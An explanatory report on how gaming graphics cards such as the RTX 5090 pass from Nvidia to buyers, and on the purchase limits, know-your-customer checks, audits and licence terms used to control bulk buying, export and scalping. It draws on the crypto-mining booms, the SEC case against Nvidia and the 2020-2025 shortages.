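# Controls on bulk purchases of gaming graphics cards by distributors and shops

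## How a gaming card reaches its buyer, and what each seller can see

A gaming card is a consumer circuit board built around a graphics processor (GPU), which draws the images in video games. The same processor can train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these processors, sells the GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, its fastest gaming cards. The United States forbids their export to China without a licence, but American shops sell them over the counter. Since the cryptocurrency-mining booms that began in 2017, manufacturers, distributors and shops have tried to control who buys such cards and how many.

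After a lawful sale, the buyer can install the card in an AI server with dozens of others, or ship it to a country it can't legally be exported to, without having to tell the shop. If the shop recorded a name and a serial number, that may be the last record of the card.

Nobody has a good count of the cards that take such routes. *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (Amir, 2026) relays reports that AI server builders were buying RTX 5090s by the pallet in September 2026, but warns that the photographs behind the story may be AI-generated. Prices are firmer evidence of strong demand. That month, *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (TweakTown, 2026) put the cheapest American listings above $5,000, against a launch price of $1,999 in 2025. But short supply could also have raised prices, whoever was buying the cards. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* had told shareholders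 to expect supply constraints on gaming products.

### Why AI users want gaming cards

Running an AI model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly. Nvidia builds dedicated circuits for this, called tensor cores, into its whole RTX line, and expects more PC owners to run AI on their own machines. Memory is usually the obstacle, because a model runs fast only if it fits in the card's memory. A model whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) take up four bits each needs half a gigabyte per billion parameters, so one with 27 billion needs about 13.5 GB plus working space, and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small businesses, includes measurements of the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a single RTX 5090.

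Training takes more cards. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a language model of two billion parameters from scratch, first on 24 RTX 5090s and then on 96. The run took 17.6 days and about $6,900 of computing, a figure that leaves out failed runs, data preparation and staff. They compared the card with an Nvidia workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, and an Nvidia data-centre chip, the H200:

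| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 209.5 | 503.8 | 989.5 |
| Two-way link between GPUs in one server | 128 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $0.31 | $1.89 | $4.00 |
| Peak computing per dollar (billion billion operations) | 2.43 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

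On these numbers, a dollar buys about 2.7 times as much computing on an RTX 5090 as on an H200. This somewhat overstates the gaming card's advantage, because its $0.31 an hour is the group's own estimate of hardware and electricity costs spread over five years, while the other prices are rental rates that include the rental company's profit margin. Still, the RTX 5090 would have to cost about $0.85 an hour before the H200 matched it, so the estimate could be too low by a fair amount and the RTX 5090 would still provide more computing per dollar.

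The RTX 5090 has less than a quarter of the H200's memory and lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Luo and colleagues add that Nvidia limits the card's tensor cores to half their real peak speed in the more precise mode of arithmetic that the table assumes, and that Nvidia's driver blocks direct transfers between cards. They bypassed the block with a modified driver, which raised the one-way transfer speed from 31.5 to 56 GB/s. That was enough for a small model, but slow links hold back a very large model much more because it has to run across many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

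Nvidia's driver licence has prohibited use in AI data centres since 2017, as Amir notes. The clause seems to have some effect, since Luo and colleagues say it is why there is no widely available public rental market for RTX 5090s. But a private cluster doesn't need a public listing, and sellers may struggle to spot a 96-card cluster because its owner can buy the cards in 96 ordinary orders instead of one conspicuous one.

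### One card's route

An RTX 5090 starts as a processor made by a contractor, because Nvidia owns no chip factory. Nvidia sells the processor to a board partner, a company such as MSI or Asus that builds finished cards. (Nvidia also sells some cards of its own design, which skip this step.) Nvidia's *Segment Information* includes board makers and distributors among its "direct customers", the firms that buy from Nvidia itself. At this stage, Nvidia's records show how many chips each company received.

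A board partner such as MSI mounts the chip, adds a cooler and puts a serial number on the card and its box. MSI's production records tie this number to a model and a date, and its shipping records can tie it to a distributor, often through the carton or pallet. The chip also has an electronic identifier that software can read, but it does not match the printed number, and MSI is the firm best placed to connect the two. The card may well then pass through Hong Kong. A substantial portion of Nvidia's products does, according to the *2026 Annual Report*, although American chip controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

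The distributor buys cards by the pallet and sells them to shops and PC builders with trade accounts, so it never deals with the person who will own the card. For each account it has a company name, a delivery address, a payment history and invoices. If its warehouse scans outgoing boxes, it also has the serial numbers in each shipment.

The detail in a shop's sales record depends on how the customer buys. An online order leaves a name, an address and an account, while a cash sale at the counter may leave only a date, a model and a price. Some shops scan the serial number at the till, largely to catch people who return a different card from the one they bought. Without that scan, no record links a particular card to its buyer. A PC builder sells the card inside a computer that has its own serial number, so the sales record doesn't include the card's number unless the builder logs its parts.

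The first buyer may then register the card with MSI for warranty service, typically giving a name, an email address, the serial number and the date of purchase. The manufacturer can therefore learn a buyer's name without the shop's help, but only if the buyer cooperates, and someone who means to export the card has little reason to register it.

If the buyer resells the card through an online marketplace, the marketplace will have both parties' accounts and perhaps a delivery address, but often no serial number. A private cash sale leaves no such record. MSI and the shop normally don't learn of either kind of sale. Nvidia acknowledges in its *2026 Annual Report* that its products are sold on the grey market, the trade in genuine goods outside a maker's authorised channel, and says this makes demand hard to forecast.

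Each firm in the channel, the chain of board partners, distributors, PC builders and retailers between Nvidia and the buyer, can see little beyond its own supplier and its own customers. This is partly for commercial reasons, because a supplier that had a distributor's customer list could sell to those customers directly. Privacy law also limits what a shop may pass on about individuals. Nvidia has limited information even about some of its largest customers. The *2026 Annual Report* describes customers who buy through several layers of intermediaries, and Nvidia can only estimate that some of them account for a tenth or more of its revenue, so it can see far less about the buyer of a single gaming card.

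An investigator with the legal power to demand records can use a card's serial number to trace it to its buyer. The investigator asks MSI which distributor received the card, then asks the distributor which shop it went to, and the shop which customer bought it. If even one warehouse or till did not scan the number, the trace fails at that point.

### What sales totals show

Firms in the channel mostly share totals with each other. Sell-in means sales into the channel, and sell-through means sales from the channel to final buyers. Suppose distributors and shops start a quarter with no RTX 5090s, take in 1,000 (sell-in) and sell 700 to final buyers (sell-through), leaving 300 in stock. In the next quarter they take in 500 and sell 750, leaving 50. Customers bought more cards in the second quarter, but anyone who saw only sell-in would conclude that demand had halved.

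Nvidia can see its deliveries in its invoices, but it depends on its partners' reports for sell-through. Electronics distributors often supply such reports in return for rebates or protection against price cuts. The *2026 Annual Report* lists the stock that partners hold as one of the reasons for Nvidia's misjudging demand.

Sell-through is the better measure of demand, but it doesn't show where the cards go. If one trader bought 200 of those 700 cards and posted them to Shenzhen, the report would still count 700 cards sold to final buyers, because the trader looks like one.

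### Four ways to control the channel

Purchase limits apply at the retail sale, where a shop caps the number of cards per customer, household, address or account. To enforce the cap, the shop only needs to recognise repeat customers and does not have to ask what the cards are for. The limits are weak against straw buyers, who buy in their own names for someone who wants to stay hidden or get past the limit.

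Monitoring bulk orders is a job for companies further up the supply chain, the board partners and distributors who sell by the carton. They need each customer's order history and some idea of what is normal for that kind of business. An order for forty RTX 5090s might be routine from a PC builder but very odd from a phone-repair shop. A buyer can get around this monitoring by splitting the order. If five distributors each sell eight cards to the same customer, none of them sees the full forty. A supplier that received sales reports naming each customer from all five could add up the orders, but those reports would be hard to get because firms guard their customer lists.

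Sellers run know-your-customer checks before a sale, when a customer opens an account or places an unusual order. They try to establish who the buyer is, who will use the goods, where, and for what purpose. They look for red flags, such as a new company with no visible business that wants delivery to a freight forwarder, and may ask for an end-user declaration, a signed statement of the goods' use and destination. These checks rely heavily on documents the buyer supplies.

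A criminal case over AI servers shows the difficulty. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, recounts that prosecutors allege Lui and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, and submitted false documents naming permissible users and destinations. A supplier that checked only the billing address would have seen a customer in City of Industry, California. The firm's accounts would have revealed more, but a supplier would not normally see them. According to the indictment, two shipping companies in Malaysia paid the firm more than $176 million in ten months. No court has yet tested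 these allegations. The case is also less closely connected to gaming cards than some headlines suggest. Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme*, reports that both cards come up in the case, but the alleged shipments ended before the RTX 5090 went on sale.

Checks do turn some buyers away. After prosecutors charged three people in another server case, Nvidia said that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us" (CRN, *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That statement covers only Nvidia's own sales, and a buyer refused by one seller can try another.

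In a reseller audit, which takes place after the sale, the manufacturer or someone it appoints compares what a reseller bought with what it has in stock and what it has invoiced. A reseller that took 500 cards and has 80 on the shelf should be able to produce invoices for 420. The auditor needs the supplier's shipping records and access to the reseller's books, which the manufacturer has to secure by contract beforehand. Matching serial numbers is a much stronger test than matching counts, since a reseller can fill a gap on the shelf with cards from elsewhere. Even a clean audit traces cards only to the reseller's own customers.

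### Three different aims

These measures can serve three different aims: sharing scarce cards fairly, stopping illegal exports, and tracing cards after they are sold. Discussions often mix these up, but a purchase can work against one aim without affecting another. An American company that buys 200 cards for AI servers in Texas deprives 200 gamers and may breach Nvidia's driver licence, but it exports nothing. Someone who buys a single RTX 5090, well within any limit, and posts it to Shenzhen without a licence breaks export law but does no harm to fair rationing. A shop that sells to anyone and records every serial number prevents neither purchase, but it can tell an investigator a year later who bought the card.

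Rationing cards, preventing exports and tracing cards also require different records. For rationing, a shop needs to recognise repeat customers while the shortage lasts, and can delete the data afterwards. To prevent an export, it needs to know the buyer's intentions before handing over the card, which is far harder. To trace a card, the seller has to record the buyer's name with the serial number and keep both for years, because the card may surface long after the sale. Knowing that this record exists may deter some exporters. The American chain Micro Center introduced a no-export declaration for RTX 5090 buyers in 2026. According to Niederste-Berg's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme*, the declaration is meant both to keep the cards in the country and to make illegal exports traceable.

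## The mining booms of 2017 to 2021: what Nvidia knew about who bought its cards

Cryptocurrency miners began buying gaming cards in bulk in 2017, and investors and gamers wanted Nvidia to say how many. Nvidia could give a figure for one specialised product, but it mostly answered that it was hard to estimate how many gaming cards miners had bought. A regulator's investigation and an eight-year lawsuit have since revealed much about the basis for that answer, so the booms are a well-documented test of whether a manufacturer can tell from channel data what its cards are used for.

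Miners earn digital coins by doing the repetitive calculations that verify transactions on a network such as Ethereum. Graphics processors did this far faster than a PC's main processor, and a gaming card could pay for itself if the coin's price was high enough. Ethereum's coin, Ether, cost under $10 on 1 January 2017 and nearly $800 a year later, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Card prices also rose. Game Informer's *Nvidia pleads with retailers to put gamers first* (2018) put the average price of a GTX 1060, a mid-range card, at about $285 in June 2017 and $460 the next January, when the card was a year and a half old.

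### A request to the shops

In January 2018 Boris Böhles, a spokesman for Nvidia in Germany, told the website ComputerBase that gamers came first. He said Nvidia recommended that its trading partners "make the appropriate arrangements" to keep gamers supplied, which left the details to the shops. TechRadar's *Nvidia says ‘gamers come first’ as it moves against miners* reported that Nvidia was asking for a maximum of two cards of the same model per person, but the statement it quoted contains no number. The figure may have come from Nvidia's own online shop, which had a two-card limit, according to Twinfinite. Newegg, a large American online retailer, had no limit and would sell a miner every GTX 1080 Ti in stock. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Asks Retailers to Ensure Gamers Get Graphics Cards* (2018) pointed out that Nvidia's request did not deal with prices either.

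DSOGaming told its readers that shops were free to ignore all this. Most shops bought their cards from distributors, so Nvidia had no supply contract with them to enforce. They also had a reason to ignore it, since a miner who would buy forty cards at an inflated price was a valuable customer. Even a shop that wanted to help had little except the size of an order to identify a miner by, and miners could keep each order small by using several shops. Purchase limits became much more common in the shortages that began in 2020.

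### The driver licence

A few weeks before the request, Nvidia had changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. Nvidia's *License For Customer Use of NVIDIA GeForce Software* describes the software as "not licensed for datacenter deployment", with an exception for blockchain processing, which includes mining. Nvidia said it had not built GeForce cards for data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reported that many customers suspected Nvidia wanted them to buy its similar but more expensive Tesla cards instead.

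The date of the change is uncertain. The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet dated it to 30 November 2017 in a customer notice that TechPowerUp reproduced, but The Register (2018) found a cached copy of the licence from 31 December without the clause. Sakura's notice also shows that the clause had some effect, because the company temporarily stopped taking new orders for a server with four GPUs. However, Sakura rented out its machines publicly, so Nvidia could find out what it was offering without help from distributors or shops.

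Because of the blockchain exception, the clause did nothing for gamers who were competing with miners. Compliance also depended on how the owner used the cards, which no seller could see. A warehouse full of GTX 1080 Tis complied with the licence while it mined Ether, but no longer complied if the owner switched the same machines to training neural networks.

A shop is not a party to the licence, which is between Nvidia and whoever uses the driver. That person normally accepts it after the sale, when installing the software. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of Lambda Labs, a company that sells GPU computers, noted that the licence did not define "datacenter". Its author guessed that a small rack in an office server room would not count and that a warehouse of servers would. A shop that wanted to apply the rule would have had to make that distinction from an order form.

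### What the SEC found

Nvidia's senior managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply for gamers, so in 2017 the company launched a processor made only for mining and marketed it to large operations. Nvidia could add up the sales of these products because it knew what they were for, and it reported them under "OEM", a category separate from Gaming. Its accounts sorted sales by what each product was designed for, regardless of who used it, so a GeForce card that a miner bought still counted as Gaming revenue.

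The SEC examined the second and third quarters of Nvidia's 2018 fiscal year, which ran roughly from May to October 2017. Gaming revenue rose 52% year over year in the second quarter and 25% in the third. Sales staff, particularly in China, reported that they believed mining had greatly increased demand for gaming cards. Other employees, "using various assumptions", estimated that mining was a significant factor in the growth. But the SEC accepted that Nvidia "could not track when and which specific Gaming GPUs" miners had bought.

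In its quarterly reports of 23 August and 21 November 2017, Nvidia named mining as a significant element of its OEM sales but did not mention it as a factor in Gaming. The SEC concluded that this combination misled investors by implying that miners had little to do with the growth in Gaming. American disclosure rules require a company to explain material changes in its results and to identify income that may not be typical of its continuing business, such as sales that depend on the price of Ether. Nvidia first told investors in its annual report of 28 February 2018 that mining was a significant factor in Gaming's growth.

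In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty, equal to about five hours of its fiscal 2018 revenue, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC applied fraud provisions that require only negligence, and it did not find that Nvidia had intended to deceive anyone. Nvidia could not identify individual miners, but the SEC did not treat this as an excuse for leaving out what Nvidia's staff believed about total sales to miners.

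### The investors' suit

Shareholders sued Nvidia in December 2018, shortly after its share price fell 28.5% in two trading sessions. They accused Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of misleading them knowingly or recklessly, a more serious accusation than the SEC later made. Huang had told analysts in August 2017 that the specialised product served "the large majority" of mining demand. The investors alleged that almost two-thirds of Nvidia's mining revenue came from GeForce cards in the Gaming category.

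In their amended complaint of May 2020, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), the investors had to explain how Huang could have known this. They relied on an alleged internal sales database and on usage data from GeForce Experience, a free Nvidia program that updates drivers and adjusts game settings. According to Mondaq's summary of the case, they also alleged that Huang received internal reports showing the true scale of mining sales. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

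Neither a sales database nor GeForce Experience, Nvidia's program for adjusting game settings, would necessarily have identified the miners. A sales database can show that distributors in China are taking far more cards than usual, but not who buys from them. GeForce Experience can report only from computers whose owners have installed it, and someone running a mining rig has little use for it. Nvidia could have compared the number of cards it sold with the number that turned up in gaming PCs, but the difference would also have included unsold stock and cards bought by gamers who never installed the program. These data could support a rough estimate of miners' total purchases, and the SEC found that Nvidia's staff had produced about that.

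Nvidia replied that it had repeatedly told investors about the miners. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in November 2017 that GeForce cards had met a portion of mining demand, "though it's difficult to quantify", and Huang said the following May that miners had bought "a lot" of its GPUs. In August 2018 Huang said that mining demand was also hard to measure because gamers could mine at night while they slept. Cards used this way served both purposes, and even their owners might struggle to say which one they had bought them for.

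The District Court dismissed the suit twice, in March 2020 and March 2021. In August 2023 an appeals court revived it against Nvidia and Huang, but not against Kress. Nvidia then asked the Supreme Court to make such suits harder to bring. It wanted to require investors who rely on internal documents to specify exactly what those documents contain, and to limit the use of outside experts in a complaint, according to *The Supreme Court Dismisses Nvidia’s Writ of Certiorari*. After hearing the arguments, the justices decided that they should not have taken the case. Their one-sentence decision, *NVIDIA Corporation v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB* (2024), issued on 11 December, settled neither question.

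The suit went back to California, where in March 2026 the judge allowed the shareholders to proceed as a group. The two sides agreed that autumn to settle for $290 million and submitted the agreement to the court on 24 November, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G. *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first hearing is on 4 February 2027, that Nvidia denies wrongdoing and that its insurers will pay most of the money. If the judge approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish what Huang knew.

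### How large the miners' share was

The March 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification*, includes some estimates of mining's share of Nvidia's Gaming revenue. Nvidia's expert had collected them from analysts' reports of the time to show that the market already knew about the miners. The highest of these put mining's share at 12.6% in the quarter to July 2017, 19.2% in the next quarter, 25.3% around the turn of the year and 15.8% by the summer of 2018. Many other analysts gave much lower figures, and the judge gave little weight to examples that either side had picked.

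Huang called mining "small" and the SEC called it significant, and both descriptions can fit figures like these because a modest share of sales can make up a large share of growth. If Gaming revenue was 100 a year earlier and none of it came from miners, which is close to what the SEC found, growth of 52% would take it to 152. A 12.6% share for miners would then be 19, more than a third of the increase. In the following quarter, again starting from 100 a year earlier, growth of 25% would take revenue to 125, and a 19.2% share would be 24, almost the whole increase. These are upper estimates.

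A better clue to how many cards miners had bought came only after the boom ended. Nvidia had been shipping cards to distributors and shops, its sales channel, to meet demand from both gamers and miners. When Ether's price fell and miners stopped buying, unsold cards piled up there. Huang assured analysts in August 2018 that Nvidia's managers were "masters at managing our channel". In November the company admitted that the stock was taking longer than expected to sell. Several analysts inferred from the size of the surplus that miners had bought more cards than Nvidia had indicated.

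RBC, a Canadian bank, concluded in January 2019 that Nvidia had earned $1.95 billion from mining, while the company had stated roughly $602 million for the same period. Nvidia's published figures, such as $289 million for the quarter to April 2018, covered its specialised mining products, so most of the gap would be gaming cards. But Morgan Stanley, which had at first suspected that mining demand was larger than Nvidia had indicated, wrote that January that it did not think it had underestimated the effect. Nvidia blamed the surplus of cards on slow price cuts and on buyers waiting for its next generation. These could account for at least part of the surplus.

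Nvidia also had its own estimates. The District Court cites an internal document that splits GeForce revenue for the quarter to April 2018 into sales to miners and other sales. The public version of the ruling blacks out the amounts, but the judge concluded from them that the specialised products had met most of the mining demand that quarter, and that the vast majority of gaming cards had gone to people who were not miners. Both conclusions helped Nvidia. The investors' expert, however, maintained that Nvidia's internal estimates of mining revenue in Gaming were substantially higher than the average among outside analysts. The judge and the expert could both be right, since the expert was not discussing that quarter alone.

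Miners returned in large numbers when coin prices rose again in late 2020. Jon Peddie Research, an American firm that tracks shipments of graphics cards, estimated that miners and speculators took about a quarter of the cards shipped in the first three months of 2021, or some 700,000 cards worth around $500 million. The firm inferred this from supply-side data on shipments and did not count sales to known miners. The figure is less useful as a measure of mining because it includes speculators, who might well have resold their cards to gamers.

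Mining is also unusually easy to measure from outside, because anyone can estimate a network's total computing power from its public records. If that total rises by 100 trillion calculations a second and a typical card manages 25 million, the increase is equivalent to four million cards. This estimate doesn't show where the cards are, whether Nvidia or its rival AMD made them, or whether they are new cards or old ones that their owners switched to mining. But it does provide an independent check on what the manufacturer says about its sales. No comparable public record exists for the AI server builders who reportedly bought RTX 5090s by the pallet in 2026, so an estimate of their share has to rely much more on what sellers know about their customers.

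## One card per customer: shortage limits from 2020 to 2025

Shops started checking their customers more closely after September 2020, when a long shortage began and one card per person became a common rule. On 17 September Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, the first of its RTX 30 generation, at $699, and it sold out almost at once. Nvidia said in *GeForce RTX 3080 Launch* (2020), an apology published four days later, that its website had ten times the peak traffic of the previous launch. It had begun shipping the processors to board partners only in August, so shops had a few weeks' production to sell. Nvidia's online shop became very slow, and the cards were gone before most people opened the email announcing them.

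The shortage outlasted the launch rush because chip production could not keep up with demand, which soon included miners again. Most shops kept prices well below what many people would pay, rather than raising them until demand fell to match supply, so they needed another way to decide who got a card.

They also faced bots, programs that watch a shop's page and place an order within seconds. Some bot users posted pictures of inboxes full of confirmed RTX 3080 orders. Nvidia said that bots had not taken the whole supply and that its staff had cancelled hundreds of orders by hand. It added a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs, to its checkout. It also began limiting customers to one RTX 3080 each, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA apologizes for RTX 3080 launch mess, but it's not enough*. Someone who ran a tool called BounceAlerts said the tool could get past the new protections.

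### What a shop counts as a customer

To enforce a limit, a shop has to count something that stands for a person, such as an account, a payment card, an address or an identity document. The easier it is for a buyer to get a second one, the weaker the limit. The table compares the main American schemes. EVGA was a board partner that also sold directly to the public, and Best Buy is a large electronics chain. None of the sellers has published figures on how often people got round its limit, so the last column is an estimate based on how each scheme worked.

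| Scheme | Key | Cost of appearing as a second buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on online orders | Usually an account, payment card or delivery address | Low, since many families have several of each |
| EVGA's queue | Email address with an EVGA account, later also a phone number | Low in money, but a late sign-up meant a long wait |
| Newegg's lottery | Newegg account, plus undisclosed checks | Low to moderate, depending on the checks |
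| Best Buy's tickets | A person standing in line | Another person's morning, or their whole night |
| Micro Center's draw | State-issued photo ID with an address, and a phone number | Another person from another household, who might not win |
| Nvidia's invitations | An Nvidia account created before a cut-off date, with a history of use | High, since a new account was no use |

### Queues and lotteries online

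EVGA replaced the race to the checkout with a queue. EVGA (2020) explained on its forum in October that customers signed up for a particular card and received a private link when their turn came. EVGA soon gave them 20 hours to use the link, so a bot's speed at the checkout no longer mattered. Customers had to sign up with the email address of an EVGA account.

EVGA limited customers to one card per part number, so someone could buy an RTX 3080 with one cooler and then another with a different cooler. A year later, after it had closed the queue to newcomers, EVGA found that some customers had received several cards while others were still waiting for their first. In October 2021 it moved people without a card ahead of those who had one, but quickly reversed the decision after customers complained that it was changing the rules for people already in line. Instead, it limited each customer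 to two places in the queue and added a text-message check to catch bots.

Newegg introduced a lottery, the Newegg Shuffle, in early 2021. Chain Store Age's *Newegg cracks down on bots and scalpers with product drawings* reported that tens of thousands of shoppers had been competing for Newegg's stock the moment a product appeared. In the lottery, account holders selected the products they wanted during a short window, and Newegg drew winners at random and gave them a limited time to pay. PC Gamer's *Newegg runs raffle where the prize is a chance to pay full* (2021) pointed out that winners might also have to buy a second product they didn't want.

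The Tom's Hardware article *Your Odds of Winning Newegg Shuffle Are Just 0.01%* put the chance of winning at one in 10,000 but also mentioned a reporter who won on the thirteenth attempt. At those odds, only about one person in 770 would win within 13 attempts. The reporter may have been very lucky, but the odds were probably better in at least some draws.

Under the Shuffle's current rules, Newegg lets a customer win only one selection per event, but a win doesn't reduce the customer's chances in the next event. The limit spreads cards among the people in one draw but doesn't stop an account from collecting several over a few months. Newegg says it has "many methods" for identifying people with multiple accounts. It doesn't describe them, which makes them harder to evade but also means outsiders can't judge how well they work.

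These checks may be getting weaker. Akamai's *Commerce security attack trends* reports that AI shopping agents now imitate human behaviour so closely that older bot-detection methods no longer work. Akamai sells bot protection, so it has an interest in stressing the problem.

### Tickets, draws and photo ID

Best Buy kept bots out of some sales by selling only in its stores, as it did on 3 June 2021 with the RTX 3080 Ti Founders Edition, a card of Nvidia's own design. PC Gamer's *Best Buy has figured out the best way for you to beat* described how staff at selected stores handed out tickets from 7:30 a.m., one per customer and only as many as there were cards. Each ticket guaranteed a card when the doors opened at 9 a.m.

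A ticket system requires no customer records, because a person can stand in only one line at a time, but it favours people with time to spare. Some customers waited more than 24 hours, according to Digital Trends' *People waited overnight at Best Buy for the RTX 3080 Ti*, and others waited overnight and still missed out. Best Buy held a similar sale in July, and Digital Trends' *Nvidia RTX 30 series sells out at Best Buy* reported that most of the cards sold almost immediately.

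Micro Center, which had 25 stores, also began with a line. For the RTX 3080 Ti launch, it handed out vouchers on a first-come basis, one per person and one per household, according to Wccftech's *How To Buy An NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Ti*. In 2021, a staff member said on a forum page, which the chain later reused for its *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs*, that scalpers, who buy scarce goods to resell at a profit, were paying people to stand in line for them. The staff member gave this as a main reason for replacing the line with a random draw.

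Micro Center began its draw for graphics cards in June 2021. At most stores, customers had to turn up between 9:00 and 9:30 on a day when cards had arrived, scan a code posted at the store, and enter their details and a phone number. Micro Center's computers checked each entry for recent purchases, according to its *Random Selection Process and FAQ*. From about 9:45, winners received a text message and had ten minutes to claim a voucher before it went to someone else. Staff asked for a state-issued driving licence or identity card, and the chain allowed one graphics card per household every 30 days.

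This was much stricter than an email check because a second entry required a second person with a different address on an official document. It also excluded some genuine customers. A student from abroad complained that the Brooklyn store had rejected both a passport, which shows no address, and a foreign driving licence. An employee replied that customers needed a state-issued document.

The random draw also made hired help less useful, because arriving early no longer guaranteed a card and a paid entrant had the same chance as everyone else.

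### The RTX 50 launch and Nvidia's invitations

When the RTX 5090 and 5080 went on sale on 30 January 2025, Micro Center returned to first-come vouchers. Its *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs* (2025) allowed only in-store purchases and one card per customer, but did not define "customer". In *What is a 'customer' according to Micro Center*, a married forum user asked whether two people at one address could each buy an RTX 5080. The only person who replied believed the limit applied to the household. PC Gamer's *Newegg Shuffle lottery system returns to give you a chance to buy* reported that Newegg had brought back its lottery for the new cards. The board partner Zotac also ran a lottery, on the chat service Discord.

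Nvidia itself invited buyers through Verified Priority Access. It first tried this in 2022 with the RTX 4090, sending invitations through its GeForce Experience app, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Testing Priority Access Program For RTX 4090 Founders Edition Buyers*. That November it opened the trial to anyone with an Nvidia account created by the 15th, the day before the RTX 4080 went on sale. Nvidia's *Continuing The Verified Priority Access Trial Program* (2022) says that each invitation contained a unique link for buying one card. Invited buyers still had to order before stock ran out.

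In February 2025 Nvidia revived the programme for the Founders Edition versions of the RTX 5090 and 5080. Only people in the United States with accounts created by 6 a.m. Pacific time on 30 January could apply. Nvidia said it would check each applicant's "region, configuration, games, and app usage", according to Dataconomy's *Want an RTX 5090* (2025), but did not say how much each counted. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Priority Access May Be Your Best Shot To Score A GeForce* (2025) called the full criteria a mystery.

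The cut-off date was the main barrier to scalpers. Nvidia announced the programme about three weeks after that date, so they could not respond by opening new accounts. A scalper who already had many accounts would also have needed a plausible gaming history on each one. Nvidia's data on how people use its cards had been a poor guide to who was mining, because miners had little reason to install the software that collected it. It worked better for choosing gamers, because Nvidia could leave out anyone it had no data on.

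However, an invitation was evidence only of what someone had done with their previous card, and a keen gamer could still sell the new RTX 5090 the day it arrived. The programme also covered only what Nvidia called a "limited number" of its own cards, while board partners' cards were sold through the usual channels. PC Guide's *Nvidia fans are finally getting the RTX 5090 for MSRP again* reported a later wave of invitations, but said that buying either card at list price had otherwise been nearly impossible since the launch.

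### What the resale market shows

The best public evidence on scalping comes from Michael Driscoll, a programmer who publishes as driscoll42. In early 2021 he collected completed sales of RTX 30 cards from eBay and StockX, a resale site. He counted about 49,600 sales worth $61.5 million since the cards' launch and estimated that resellers had made $15.2 million in profit. Prices were still rising, partly because of new US tariffs.

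| Card | List price | Sold on eBay | Median eBay price | Premium over list price | Sold on StockX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | 5,539 | $667 | 67% | 1,955 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | 11,684 | $809 | 62% | 3,697 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | 14,066 | $1,300 | 86% | 3,473 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | 7,775 | $2,159 | 44% | 1,491 |

Driscoll removed fake listings, such as those for a picture of a card or an empty box, by searching for telltale words, checking suspicious sellers by hand and discarding every sale below list price. The last step also removed any genuine bargains, which raised the medians slightly. The premiums also overstate resellers' margins somewhat, because many board partners' cards had retail prices above Nvidia's list price. But Driscoll acknowledged that he had surely missed some sales, and his count excludes local sales and those on other websites.

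Driscoll's data can't show what share of all cards scalpers bought. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought 700,000 cards in one quarter in early 2021, about 25% of the total, which implies shipments of about 2.8 million. His count is less than 2% of that. The comparison is rough because he covered a longer period but only one generation of cards. Still, it suggests that these two sites handled a small part of the supply.

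Many of the sellers were also small. About 22% had sold just one RTX 30 card, and just over a third had sold one or two. A one-card limit doesn't stop someone from buying a single card and reselling it. However, larger sellers must account for a bigger share of the cards than of the sellers. Some apparently small sellers may also have been the same person, since an eBay account is no better proof of identity than a Newegg account.

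Driscoll's count can't show whether the limits worked either. It ends before Best Buy's ticket sales and Micro Center's draw, and covers only the first weeks of the Newegg Shuffle. Measuring the limits' effect would require tracking individual cards from shop to eBay and comparing resales of those sold under different rules.

The figures on bots are weaker still, because nearly all of them measure web traffic rather than purchases. The security company Imperva reported that bot activity on retail sites rose by 788% between September and October 2020, according to PC Gamer's *Graphics card stock got you down*. In 2026 BGR's *Researchers Claim That Scalper Bots Are Taking Over 90% Of Traffic* reported a similar claim about one retailer of computer memory. But a bot that checks a page every second for a week makes 604,800 requests, even if it buys nothing, while a person might buy a card after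 opening ten pages. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for bots' share of graphics-card purchases. The hundreds of orders Nvidia cancelled come closest, but the company did not say how many it had received.

### The Grinch bots bill

Some Democrats in Congress have proposed making it illegal to get round online purchase limits, using a 2016 law against ticket bots as a model. The latest version, the *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2025*, would ban circumventing the technical measures that a website uses to enforce posted purchase limits or manage its stock. It would also ban selling goods that the seller knew, or should have known, were obtained in this way. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, would enforce it.

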